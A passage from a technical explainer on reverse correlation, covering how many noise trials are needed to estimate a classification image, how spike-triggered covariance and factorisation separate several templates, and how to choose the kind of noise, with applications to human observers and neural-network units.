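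Along the template, this average has an expected length of ρ√(2/π), because √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average size of a standard Gaussian number when its sign is ignored. The other d − 1 directions have no effect on the answer. Multiplying their noise by +1 or −1 leaves its variance at one, so averaging N trials leaves an error with variance 1/N in each direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, these errors combine to a length of about √((d − 1)/N). The cosine is the length along the template divided by the total length, which gives

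cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + π(d − 1)/(2ρ²N))

Solving for N gives the number of trials needed for a target cosine c:

N ≈ (π/2) × (d − 1)/ρ² × c²/(1 − c²)

For a cosine of 0.9 and no internal noise (ρ = 1), this comes to about 6.7 trials per input.

| Input | d | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 410 | 5,200 | 61,000 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1,600 | 20,600 | 238,000 |
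| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 79,000 | 1.0 million | 11.6 million |

The sizes are those of MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's pictures and the usual input to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The number of trials needed is proportional to the number of inputs but rises much faster with accuracy. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes nearly twelve times as many trials.

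An investigator who doesn't know the true template can estimate an estimated template's cosine with it by running the experiment twice with fresh noise. The two runs have the same true template but independent errors, so the expected cosine between their estimates is the square of each estimate's cosine with the true template. If the cosine between the two estimates is 0.81, each has a cosine of about 0.9 with the true template.

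### Internal noise and rare responses

If the observer's internal variation is as large as the variation from the external noise, ρ² is 0.5 and the experiment needs twice as many trials as it would with no internal variation. One can measure ρ² by presenting the same noise twice and counting how often the answers agree. For an unbiased linear observer, the expected agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ²)/π, so agreement on two thirds of the repeats means ρ² is 0.5.

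The same derivation covers other kinds of response. Let R² be the share of the variance in the response that the best linear template explains. Then, approximately,

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(R²N))

For an unbiased yes/no answer, R² is 2ρ²/π. For a real-valued response, such as the weighted sum itself, R² is ρ², so the number of trials needed falls by a factor of π/2. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 then takes about 3,300, 13,100 and 640,000 trials for the three inputs in the table. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero falls in between, needing 1.36 times as many trials as a linear response if its threshold is at zero and the investigator subtracts the average response first.

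These figures are for simple averaging. Regression can need far fewer trials when the response is real-valued and has no internal noise. If the unit is exactly linear, each trial gives one equation in 784 unknowns, so 784 trials determine the template exactly. A yes/no response shows only which side of the criterion the total fell on, so no fixed number of trials determines the template exactly.

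Estimating a template takes more trials when the response is rare. If the observer says "yes" on a fraction p of trials, R² is ρ²φ(Z(p))²/(p(1 − p)), with φ and Z as before. Compared with a response given on half of trials, one given on 25% needs only 18% more trials, one given on 1% needs about nine times as many, and one given on 0.1% needs about 56 times as many. For 784 pixels and a cosine of 0.9, the 0.1% case needs about 294,000 trials, of which only about 294 are "yes". Each "yes" trial provides a lot of information about the template, because the noise must resemble the template closely to produce a "yes", but almost all the other trials provide very little.

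A network that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes picks each class for about 0.1% of inputs if it spreads its answers evenly, so recording only whether it picked a particular class yields little information per trial. Using the class's real-valued score as the response avoids this problem. Psychologists often avoid it by showing two images on each trial, one with a noise pattern added to a base picture and one with the same pattern subtracted, and asking which looks more like the target. The participant must choose one, so every trial is as informative as an unbiased yes/no answer.

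### Averaging gradients

Stein's identity lets an investigator who has a network's weights average gradients instead of noise patterns. For a linear unit a single gradient is the template. For other units, the number of gradients depends on how much they vary from one image to the next. Let V be the average squared distance of a gradient from the mean gradient, divided by the squared length of the mean. With M gradients,

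cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + V/M)

This formula doesn't include the number of inputs, so if V is 10, 43 gradients give a cosine of 0.9 for an image of any size. Because R² cannot exceed one, averaging noise would take at least 3,300 trials to reach the same cosine for 784 pixels and at least 640,000 for 150,528. A gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as a response alone, which hardly affects the comparison.

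Noise is still useful where gradients are unavailable or zero, as with a person, a model available only through an interface, or a network's final decision. It also needs fewer trials than averaging gradients when V is larger than about d/R², which can happen if the response has many steep, narrow ripples. Researchers who want to compare a network with people may prefer to run the same experiment on both. For a small network, a million responses may take only minutes, so noise can be good enough even when it is less efficient.

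### Trial numbers in human studies

People can't provide a million responses. Duwell and Greenberg, in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*, say visual experiments usually require 5,000 to 10,000 trials, which they call a severe practical limit. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments with pure noise typically needed thousands of trials per person, and adding the noise to a blurred base image reduced this to several hundred.

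A base image reduces the number of trials needed, even though the number of weights to estimate stays the same. One reason may be that people respond more consistently when every stimulus looks like a face. The result also looks like a face from the start, because researchers add the averaged noise back to the base image before anyone inspects it.

Lick, Carpinella and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, tested how the number of trials affects such images. They showed 36 students up to 700 pairs of noisy silhouettes and asked which of each pair looked more like a woman's body. For each student they computed images from the first 100, 300, 500 and 700 trials, and 369 other people then judged the sex of the bodies. The judges' sensitivity, where zero means guessing, was 0.64 for images from 100 trials, 0.97 for 300, 0.99 for 500 and 1.04 for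 700. Ratings of clarity did not differ significantly. Lick and colleagues concluded that 300 trials may be the best compromise for this task, but warned that faces might need more.

The study measured whether people could recognise the images, but it had no true template to compare them with. The noise consisted of wave patterns at five scales, or about 4,100 random contrasts per image if the patches at each scale tile the picture. By the formula, even an observer with no internal noise would reach a cosine with the true template of only 0.12 after 100 trials, 0.21 after 300 and 0.31 after 700. The match should therefore have improved by about half between 300 and 700 trials, although the judges' scores had levelled off. A judge may need only a hint about the waist and shoulders to tell a woman's body from a man's, and an image can supply that even when most of its detail is error. An investigator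 looking for an unnamed feature doesn't know which detail matters, so 300 trials would be a poor guide to how many they need.

More trials can make an estimate worse if people stop paying attention, as *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues, 2019) warns. Suppose a participant responds carefully for 150 trials and then guesses. After 300 trials, the average is only as accurate as one from 75 careful trials, and after 500 it is only as accurate as one from 45, because the guesses dilute the template faster than they average out the error.

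Offering more choices per trial can also shorten the task. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (2024), showed participants 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time instead of two. In the linear model, picking the best of 12 independent noise images matches the accuracy of the usual two-image task in about a quarter of the trials, but participants have to look at more faces overall. When the first experiment held the total number of faces constant, judges rated the images from both methods as equally good. The results of a second experiment favoured the new method.

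### Whitening the stimuli

Independently generated noise images still resemble one another slightly by chance. Compton and colleagues remove this overlap before the experiment by whitening the images, a transformation that makes them uncorrelated with each other and requires no assumptions about the template. When there are more trials than pixels, some overlap remains, because at most d images of d pixels can be mutually perpendicular, but whitening then makes the pixels nearly uncorrelated across trials.

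In simulations, the observers' template was an S recovered from one of Gosselin and Schyns's participants. With 5,000 whitened images, the estimate correlated at 0.89 with the template. Matching this with ordinary noise took 40,000 images. Whitening helped most when the number of trials was close to the number of pixels.

The linear model predicts a smaller reduction in trials. Once the pixels are exactly uncorrelated, the part of the response that the template explains no longer adds to the error. For a yes/no observer without internal noise, the error variance falls to 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of its original value, which reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of 2.8 rather than eight. Some of the difference may come from another step in the procedure, which subtracts each image's average brightness. If the S template had a nonzero average, overall brightness would have affected responses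 to the ordinary images, much as internal noise does, but not responses to the whitened ones.

Regression reduces the number of trials needed by a similar amount without changing the stimuli. In the 784-pixel example, it needs about 2,700 trials to reach a cosine of 0.9, while averaging needs 5,200. But it does worse than averaging when there are barely more trials than pixels. Internal noise reduces the benefit of both techniques. When ρ² is 0.5, uncorrelated pixels reduce the number of trials needed by only about a third. Whitening also requires the experimenter to generate all the images in advance and invert a matrix with a row for every trial.

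### Assuming a smooth or sparse template

Assumptions about the template can reduce the number of trials even more. If its weights are constant within 4-by-4-pixel blocks, a template for a 28-by-28 image has only 49 unknown weights, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes 320 trials instead of 5,200. But if the true template contains thin lines, the blocks will average them away.

A gentler approach penalises differences between neighbouring weights without forbidding them. The investigator chooses the weights β that maximise

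log-likelihood(β) − λ Σ (βᵢ − βⱼ)²

where the sum covers pairs of neighbouring inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-likelihood measures how well the weights predict the observed answers. A large λ gives a smoother template, and researchers usually choose the value that best predicts trials they left out of the fit.

The smoothness penalty helped Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013), in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, to study how people distinguish "aba" from "ada" in noise. Three listeners, two of them among the researchers, each judged 10,000 sounds over about three hours, spread across as much as a week. The experiment continually adjusted the volume of the speech to keep them about 75% correct. The researchers divided each sound into 46 frequency bands and 30 time steps, giving 1,380 inputs. By the formula, an ideal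 listener would reach a cosine of about 0.9 with this many trials, but real listeners' internal noise would lower it. Varnet and colleagues expected a fit without a penalty to be too noisy to read and to predict new trials badly, because it would fit chance patterns in the particular noise samples. With the penalty, the template showed that listeners relied on a change in the second formant, one of the resonances of the vocal tract. Phoneticians had proposed this cue in the 1950s, so the result was mainly a test of the method.

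The other common assumption is sparsity, meaning that most weights are zero, either for the pixels or after the investigator rewrites the image as a sum of standard patterns such as waves or blurred spots. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the number of trials needed can grow roughly as k log(d/k) instead of d, according to compressed sensing theory. A typical method penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes small ones to exactly zero. Compton and colleagues credit this approach with large gains, including in work by Roop and colleagues.

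A method that assumes sparsity works only if the template is sparse in the chosen patterns. A template spread thinly over the whole image, such as a fine texture, has few weights that stand out, and a method that assumes sparsity in pixels may return a few isolated dots. Compton and colleagues object that such assumptions limit the main attraction of reverse correlation, which is that it can produce an estimate without expectations about the answer. Their objection matters most for unnamed features, because the investigator has little basis for deciding whether these should be smooth or sparse. The investigator can at least detect a bad choice by trying several assumptions on the same trials and comparing how well each predicts new responses.

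### Telling a template from chance

Averaging always returns an image, even if the responses were random. Brinkman and colleagues point out that using independent raters doesn't solve this problem, because raters can see meaning in random noise. Ratings also depend on context, so a male face may get a different rating when it appears among female faces.

Averaging across participants can also make a chance difference look reliable. In a common procedure, one group of people produces the images, researchers average them within each condition, and a second group rates the averages. Even if the first group chose entirely at random, the averages from two conditions would differ, perhaps with one mouth slightly more turned up. A hundred raters could agree that this face looks friendlier, and the result would be highly significant. Adding raters gives a more precise measure of how people see these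 two images, but it can't show whether another group of participants would have produced the same difference.

Cone and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*. Schmitz and colleagues (2024) report that Cone's team estimated that about 66% of past studies might have inflated false positive rates. The remedy is to have raters judge each participant's image separately, so that the analysis includes the variation between participants. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, a 2026 study of how people picture autistic men and women, did this with 527 individual images. An individual image is much noisier than an averaged one because it is based on far fewer trials.

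A permutation test avoids human judgement. The investigator shuffles the responses among the trials, which destroys any relation between response and noise, and recomputes the classification image. Repeating this thousands of times shows what chance can produce. If some trials included a signal, the responses must be shuffled separately for trials with and without it. To test individual pixels, the investigator records the largest absolute value in each shuffled image and accepts a pixel in the real image only if its absolute value exceeds 95% of these maxima. Without this correction, a 5% test on 784 pixels would produce about 39 false positives.

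With 784 pixels and a cosine of 0.9, a typical weight is only about two standard errors from zero, but the corrected threshold is about four. A template can therefore be accurate as a whole even if few of its pixels pass the test. Pixel tests are best at finding templates concentrated in a few places.

If the investigator has smoothed the image, neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, and a correction that counts every pixel as a separate test is too strict. Random-field theory instead estimates how many peaks a smooth random image would have above a given height. In two dimensions, the expected number above a threshold of t standard errors is approximately

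0.176 × (A/F²) × t × exp(−t²/2)

where A is the area in pixels and F is the width of a smoothed spot at half its height. For a 256-by-256 image with F = 16, a threshold of about 4.1 keeps the expected number of false peaks at 0.05, while a correction for 65,536 separate tests would require 4.8. A cluster test uses the same theory to ask whether a connected region above some lower threshold is larger than chance would produce. Brinkman and colleagues note that these tests require choices about smoothing and thresholds, and that the choice between testing peaks and clusters assumes something about whether the template is concentrated or spread out.

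Their own measure, infoVal, tests the whole image at once. It uses the length of the classification image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Consistent responses select similar noise patterns, which reinforce each other in the average and make it longer. A computer simulates 10,000 participants who respond at random to the same stimuli, and

infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length)/(1.4826 × MAD)

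where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the simulated lengths. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Scores above 1.96 count as evidence that the responses weren't random.

When Brinkman and colleagues asked people to choose the more male or more female of two noisy faces over 1,000 trials, 68% of participants in a laboratory and 54% of those online passed the threshold for informational value. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the computer code had left out a constant, which made the scores almost 50% too high. In their corrected simulation, 0.6% of participants who responded at random passed, compared with about 4% in the uncorrected one. The power to detect someone who guessed on three quarters of 1,000 trials fell from 55% to 30%. The 68% and 54% figures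 are therefore presumably too high. The error changed all scores by nearly the same factor, so it shouldn't affect another finding, that participants with higher scores produced more similar images when they repeated the task a few days later.

Passing a test of this kind takes far fewer trials than estimating the template accurately. For 784 pixels of white noise and an ideal yes/no observer, the statistic in a length test reaches 1.96 after about 120 trials, when the expected cosine between the estimated and true templates is 0.3.

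Held-out prediction gives a better idea of accuracy. The investigator estimates the template from some trials and uses it to predict the responses on others. For an unbiased linear observer, the expected share of correct predictions is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ × cosine)/π

A template with a cosine of 0.9 would predict 86% of answers if there were no internal noise. If ρ² were 0.5, it would predict 72%, and even a perfect template would predict only 75%. Accuracy on new trials should therefore be compared with the accuracy a perfect template would reach, which can be estimated by presenting the same noise stimuli more than once.

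If a network always gives the same response to the same input, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 100%. Suppose its template predicts 60% of new responses, and two independent estimates of that template agree almost perfectly. More trials won't improve the predictions, because the estimate is already accurate. Most of what determines the response isn't a single weighted sum of the pixels.

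## Responses that one average cannot describe

A unit that squares a weighted sum of the noise has activation (**w**·**n**)², where **w** has length one. It responds equally to a noise pattern and its negative, so its classification image stays blank however many trials the investigator runs. Complex cells in the visual cortex behave much like this. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006) simulated one as the sum of two squared filter outputs. The simulated cell fired 4,298 spikes in response to 50,000 noise inputs of 48 values each, and the average of the inputs that triggered spikes had no visible structure.

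An average can also show a pattern that the unit is not tuned to. In another of their simulations, the neuron had four filters, each tuned to a different orientation. The neuron squared positive filter outputs, set negative ones to zero, and added the results. The average was an unoriented spot with a surround of the opposite sign, so an investigator who saw only the average would have mistaken the neuron for a spot detector.

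A pattern that may appear in several places causes a similar problem. Suppose a unit looks for a thin bright line, with weights (−1, 2, −1), at three neighbouring positions in a row of five pixels. It replaces negative sums with zero and adds up the rest. The expected classification image is proportional to the sum of the three shifted patterns:

(−1, 2, −1, 0, 0) + (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 2, −1) = (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1)

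This looks like two bright lines with a gap between them. The middle pixel has a weight of zero, although a bright line there activates the unit. If the unit searches the whole image, every pixel away from the border gets the same average weight, which is zero for this pattern. Many image networks search this way by applying the same small filter at every position and then pooling the results.

### Comparing variances

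The squared unit does affect the noise in a way that one can measure. It responds most when **w**·**n** is either very positive or very negative, so the inputs that activate it are more spread out along **w** than the noise as a whole. Spike-triggered covariance looks for such differences in spread. If f(**n**) is the response to noise pattern **n**, the response-weighted covariance is

C = Σ f(**n**) **nn**ᵀ / Σ f(**n**)

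where the sums run over all trials. For an all-or-nothing response, C is simply the covariance of the inputs that produced a response. (If their average isn't zero, one subtracts it from each input first.)

For the squared unit, let u = **w**·**n**, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ². The average of u² is σ² and the average of u⁴ is 3σ⁴, so the variance along **w** is

E[u² × u²] / E[u²] = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ²

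In any direction perpendicular to **w**, the noise is independent of u, so weighting by u² leaves its variance at σ². The investigator finds **w** by computing the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along those directions. Here the eigenvalue for **w** is 3σ² and all the others are σ².

When the variance along a direction is unusually low, inputs with a large component along it, positive or negative, tend to suppress the response. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that divided its response to one filter by a term that grew with the squared outputs of two others. The average recovered the first filter, and two eigenvalues well below the rest revealed the directions of the two suppressive filters.

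If the network's weights are available, a similar method works with gradients. The gradient of the squared unit is 2(**w**·**n**)**w**, which averages to zero but always points along **w** or in the opposite direction. Averaging the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ instead of ∇f prevents the opposite signs from cancelling. The averaged matrix's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span all the directions that affect the response to the noise.

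### Which eigenvectors to keep

In a finite experiment, the eigenvalues vary even if the response is unrelated to the noise. With m responses and d inputs, chance alone spreads them over roughly the range from σ²(1 − √(d/m))² to σ²(1 + √(d/m))². For 48 inputs and 1,891 spikes, this range is 0.71σ² to 1.34σ², so an eigenvalue of 1.2σ² would not be evidence that the response is related to the noise.

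Schwartz and colleagues recommend a nested test. The investigator shifts the spikes in time by a random amount relative to the noise, recomputes the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and repeats this 1,000 times to get a 95% range for each. For a network that treats every input separately, shuffling the responses among trials has the same effect. If a real eigenvalue falls outside its range, the investigator accepts the most extreme one, removes its direction from the data and repeats the test on what remains, recomputing the ranges because they depend on the number of remaining dimensions. In one simulated case, the test rejected the hypotheses of zero and two suppressive directions and accepted the hypothesis of four.

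The test can miss a real feature when the noise is strongly correlated. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* describes a simulated neuron with one relevant feature for which no eigenvalue was significant. The variance along the true feature did clearly differ from the values for random spike trains, so the data were sufficient to confirm the feature once it was known, but not to find it by searching every direction.

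Covariance is also more sensitive than averaging to the shape of the noise distribution. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with two-valued noise in the suppression example, they found four significant suppressive directions, two of which were artefacts. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) shows that the noise does not have to be Gaussian if all patterns of the same length are equally likely. The variance may then also change in the irrelevant directions, but by the same amount in all of them, so the relevant directions can usually still be distinguished.

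### Why covariance needs more data

According to Schwartz and colleagues, the error in the angle of an estimated filter eventually shrinks as √(d/m), whether the filter comes from an average or a covariance. Estimating a filter from the covariance is therefore not as much harder as the number of entries suggests. For 784 pixels, the average has 784 entries and the covariance matrix has 307,720 distinct ones. In practice, the difference in difficulty depends on how strongly each pattern affects the variance.

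Suppose the probability of a response is proportional to the sum of k squared filters, all perpendicular and equally strong. The variance along each filter is then σ²(1 + 2/k), so the more patterns there are, the less each one stands out. Random-matrix theory gives the number of responses at which the leading eigenvectors begin to contain any information about the filters, and the number at which they have a cosine of 0.9 with the true subspace. For 784 pixels, these are approximately:

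| Squared filters | Variance along each | Responses to detect them | Responses for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3σ² | 200 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2σ² | 800 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 1.2σ² | 20,000 | 120,000 |

These figures are counts of responses, not trials. If 5% of inputs produce a response, the last figure means 2.4 million trials, compared with 5,200 for a linear yes/no observer. For a unit that adds rectified sums, the average is still a blend, but it doesn't become harder to estimate as patterns are added. Covariance also fails more abruptly than averaging. With too few trials, the average is noisy but still slightly resembles the template, while the top eigenvector is essentially random below the detection threshold.

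Schwartz and colleagues report that in experiments on the visual cortex, a good characterisation typically needed at least 100 spikes per input dimension. They suggest running a pilot experiment, estimating the error by resampling the trials, and extrapolating with the √(d/m) rule.

### A subspace instead of separate patterns

Suppose a unit has two filters, (1, 1, 0, 0), which adds pixels 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 1, 1), which adds pixels 3 and 4. The unit squares each positive sum and adds the results. The average is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1), and the covariance analysis adds the direction (1, 1, −1, −1). These two directions span the same plane as the filters, so together they determine which inputs affect the unit. But neither is one of the unit's filters, and the second wrongly suggests that the unit computes a contrast between two halves of the image.

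Eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, but a unit's patterns needn't be. Even when the patterns are perpendicular, there may be no single correct pair. If the unit squares both sums regardless of sign, rotating the two filters within their plane leaves every response unchanged, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the original pair from the rotated one. If the unit squares only positive sums, its response does differ between directions in the plane, and further analysis can use this difference. Dictionaries learned from activations can have a related problem.

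For one or two directions, the investigator can estimate the response directly by dividing the line or plane into bins and computing the fraction of inputs in each bin that produced a response. On a plane, a ring of high values suggests two squared filters, while separate ridges suggest alternative patterns. Twenty bins per direction make 400 bins for a plane but 64 million for six directions, so larger subspaces require assumptions about the form of the response.

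### Searching by information

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, replaced averages and variances with a measure that detects any change in distribution. For a candidate direction **v**, they compare the distribution of x = **v**·**s** over all inputs **s** with its distribution over the inputs that produced a spike:

I(**v**) = ∫ P(x | spike) log₂[P(x | spike)/P(x)] dx

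They then adjust **v** to maximise this information. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian, so the method also works with photographs or recorded sounds. It can find the filter of a squared unit because large positive and large negative values of x both become more common, even though the mean of x stays at zero.

This approach also shows when to stop adding directions. Sharpee and colleagues estimate the total information per spike by repeating the same inputs, which requires no model of the neuron. If the best single direction falls short of that total by more than limited data would explain, they search for two directions together, and so on. For a network unit with a deterministic yes/no response, the total is log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of inputs that produce a "yes". A unit that responds to half of its inputs therefore carries one bit per "yes". If the best direction gives only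 0.6 bits, a single template cannot fully describe the unit.

Schwartz and colleagues point out that the search has no closed-form solution and can stop at a direction that is only locally the best. When they wrote, researchers had used it for subspaces of one or two dimensions. The search still does not determine which of the equivalent sets of directions within a subspace to use.

### Using a signal to separate templates

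Sorting the noise more finely can reveal several templates in a task with known signals. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin showed people a faint white square in one of four places and asked only whether it was in the top or bottom half. A person might use a single "top" template covering both upper places, or a separate template for each. Ordinary averaging gives weight to both places in either case.

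Gold and colleagues therefore made a separate average for each combination of signal and response, eight in all. Noise at top left and top right should have equal influence wherever the square was if people use a single template, but noise where the square appeared should matter more if they use several. This is because the signal has already raised the output of the template for that location, and the decision rule magnifies further changes to it. In simulations, noise at the square's location had the same weight as noise at the other location with a single template, and about 2.5 times the weight with several. The ratio was also about 2.5 for four people who each completed 4,000 trials. On the 135 trials where the two models strongly predicted opposite answers, people's answers matched those of the multiple-template model 113 times.

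In a second task, people sorted striped patterns by stripe width, and the results were less clear. The averages again depended on which pattern had been present, but the multiple-template model predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template model. These results are good evidence against one template per category, but weaker evidence for the particular templates Gold and colleagues assumed.

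The same idea helps when a pattern may appear anywhere. Abbey and Eckstein describe signal clamping, a method by Tjan and Nandy that analyses the noise covering the target on trials with a wrong answer. The experimenter knows where the target was, and the noise there must have made it harder to recognise, so averaging that noise shows the template's negative at that position.

Suppose a unit in a network reports the largest output of a template applied at 100 positions. In pure noise, each position has the largest output about 1% of the time, so the classification image blends 100 shifted copies of the template. If the investigator adds a signal strong enough that one position nearly always wins, the noise around it gives an unblurred template. This requires a signal that activates the unit, and nobody has one at the start for an unnamed feature. The investigator could use a patch from a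 photograph that activates the unit strongly, but the result then describes only the pattern that this patch happens to bring out.

### Factorising the inputs that drew a response

Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, wanted to find the separate patterns without knowing any of them. They studied ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, which combine signals from several smaller bipolar cells. They collected the noise inputs that preceded a cell's spikes in a matrix S, with one row per spike and one column per pixel, and approximated it as

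S ≈ WM

Each row of M is a pattern, or module, and W contains the amount of each module in each input. The entries of M cannot be negative. In the four-pixel example, this rules out (1, 1, −1, −1) but still allows the blend (1, 1, 1, 1). *Neural System Identification with Spike-triggered Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty for pixels that belong to many modules, which favours the two separate patterns.

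Liu and colleagues tested the factorisation method on a simulated cell with five overlapping 4-by-4 patches in an image of 16 by 16 pixels. It recovered all five from 3,500 spikes, and its performance levelled off at about 1,500. On recordings from salamander retinas, covariance analysis did not clearly separate relevant eigenvalues from irrelevant ones and returned wave-like patterns that covered the whole receptive field. Similar patches spread evenly over an area would be expected to produce these patterns, because the covariance between two pixels then depends mainly on the distance between them, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are approximately waves. Factorisation returned compact spots. The researchers also recorded from 17 bipolar cells, and nine closely matched a spot found from the ganglion cells' spikes alone. They expected some to have no match, since a bipolar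 cell doesn't connect to every ganglion cell nearby.

The user must choose the number of modules, but choosing too many seems to do little harm. When Jia and colleagues used five modules for four true patches, the extra module looked like noise. When they changed the patches but kept the stimuli the same, the modules changed accordingly, so the method wasn't just finding structure in the stimuli. Shah, Brackbill and colleagues pursue the same goal by clustering in *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* (2020).

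The main limitation of factorisation is its assumption that the weights within each module share one sign. This suits the retina, where the patches are roughly spots of one polarity. An edge detector needs both positive and negative weights, so factorisation would have to split it into a bright part and a dark part. Both retinal studies also relied on compactness to tell real modules from noise, and this criterion would count against a feature spread thinly over the image.

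### Checking whether one template is enough

Most of these methods take more work than a simple average, so it makes sense to check first whether a single template is adequate. A unit has a single template if its response is h(**w**·**n**) for some curve h, which need not be straight. The following checks start with the one that takes the least work.

1. Present a few thousand noise patterns and their negatives. The average depends only on the differences f(**n**) − f(−**n**). If these are close to zero while the responses themselves vary a lot, the classification image will stay blank, and the investigator should go straight to covariance or gradients.
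2. Fit a curve that relates the template's output to the response, and check whether the two together predict responses to fresh noise as accurately as internal noise allows.
3. Estimate the template at two noise levels, with two independent runs at each. For a single template, the direction should not change. If the two runs at the low level have a cosine of r₁ with each other and those at the high level r₂, the expected cosine between runs at different levels is √(r₁r₂). With 0.81 and 0.64, it is 0.72, and a value reliably below this means that the template has changed.
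4. If some trials contained a signal, compare the template from those trials with the template from the others in the same way.
5. Remove the template's direction from the noise and apply the nested covariance test to the rest. No other direction should have an unusual variance.

A unit that adds two rectified sums, with no other threshold, passes the third check because its blend is the same at every noise level. But it fails the fifth check if there are enough trials, since for perpendicular filters of equal strength the variance along the difference between them is 1.5σ². An investigator who has the weights can also test for a single template by computing gradients at many noise inputs. If there is only one template, the gradients are all parallel.

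Ahumada's early listeners failed the fourth check, since no single filter described their answers both with and without the tone. In *Dynamic Reweighting of Auditory Modulation Filters*, a more recent hearing study, the templates from trials with and without the target differed too much for a single template followed by a curve to explain the responses. Efficiency provides another check for human observers. In *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler prove that if an observer is linear apart from internal noise, the classification image determines how efficiently they perform the task. A mismatch between predicted and measured efficiency therefore counts against the linear model.

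Passing every check shows that a template is adequate for the noise used in the experiment. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, asked ten people to detect a faint patch of vertical stripes in four kinds of noise, which varied individual pixels, vertical bars, the orientation of stripes or their width. Within each kind, templates from trials with and without the target matched, covariance showed no additional structure, and efficiency was close to the prediction. Yet no single template and curve could account for the results from all four, so Neri had to add a small circuit that adjusted the strength of the response to the stimulus.

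## Choosing the kind of noise

Each of Neri's four kinds of noise varied a different property of the image, and every experimenter has to decide which properties to vary. More structured noise takes fewer random numbers to describe, so estimating a template takes fewer trials, but the template can reveal fewer features.

Suppose an experimenter builds each noise image from k random numbers **z** instead of d independent pixels, so that **n** = B**z**. Each column of the matrix B is a pattern that the noise can contain. If the numbers in **z** are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², Stein's identity becomes

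E[**z** f(B**z**)] = σ² Bᵀ E[∇f(B**z**)]

The right side depends only on the component of the average gradient that lies in the span of the columns of B. The rest of the template is lost, and running more trials will not recover it.

A 28-by-28 image of noise made from 4-by-4-pixel blocks has 49 independent values instead of 784. Suppose the blocks can reproduce half of the squared length of a linear observer's template. The estimate's cosine with the true template then can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. If the observer has no internal noise, the cosine after 300 trials is 0.63 with block noise and only 0.44 with white noise. White noise gives the better estimate after about 1,100 trials, and by 5,200 trials the cosine is 0.90 with white noise and 0.70 with block noise. An investigator who assumes a smooth template during the analysis can drop the assumption and reanalyse the same trials,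 but no analysis can recover variation that the stimuli didn't contain.

| What varies at random | Numbers per image | Trials for a cosine of 0.9 | What people or a model have fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | 1.0 million | Image size and noise strength |
| Wave patterns added to a base image | about 4,100 | 27,000 | The base image and the set of waves |
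| Which cells of an 8 × 8 grid are visible | 64 | 420 | The photograph, the grid and the filling for hidden cells |
| The input to an image generator | 512 | 3,400 | What the generator learned from its training images |
| Features from a layer of an image classifier | 1,024 | 6,900 | The classifier, its training images and the layer |

These trial counts assume an observer who answers yes or no, has no internal noise and responds linearly to the numbers being varied. The cosine covers only those numbers, so 420 trials with masks yield a map of 64 cells.

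Noise with independent pixels suits a target that always has nearly the same pixels, like the letter S in a fixed position. Dogs vary in colour, pose and position, so a pixel average would blend all these variations together. This kind of noise may also hardly ever activate a unit deep in a network, so collecting enough responses would take many more trials.

### Noise on a base image

Adding the noise to a base image **b** changes the response from f(**n**) to f(**b** + **n**), and the template becomes the average gradient of f around **b**. For a linear observer, the base image acts like any other signal and doesn't affect the template. For any other system, the template describes behaviour near **b** and may differ for another base image.

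In studies of how people picture faces, the base image is typically a blurred face, so the researchers have already chosen the concept "face", along with a pose, a hairline and the lighting. The participant only chooses *which* face looks trustworthy. Researchers can check how much the responses contributed to the final picture by looking at the averaged noise alone and by repeating the experiment with a different base image.

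An investigator who doesn't know what a unit responds to has no obvious base image. A photograph that activates the unit moderately is a reasonable choice, because noise can then push the activation up or down. However, the template will describe the unit's behaviour only around what that photograph shows.

### Bubbles

Gosselin and Schyns introduced a different kind of noise, called Bubbles, in 2001. Their method hides a picture behind a mask with randomly placed, soft-edged holes and records which holes help people answer correctly.

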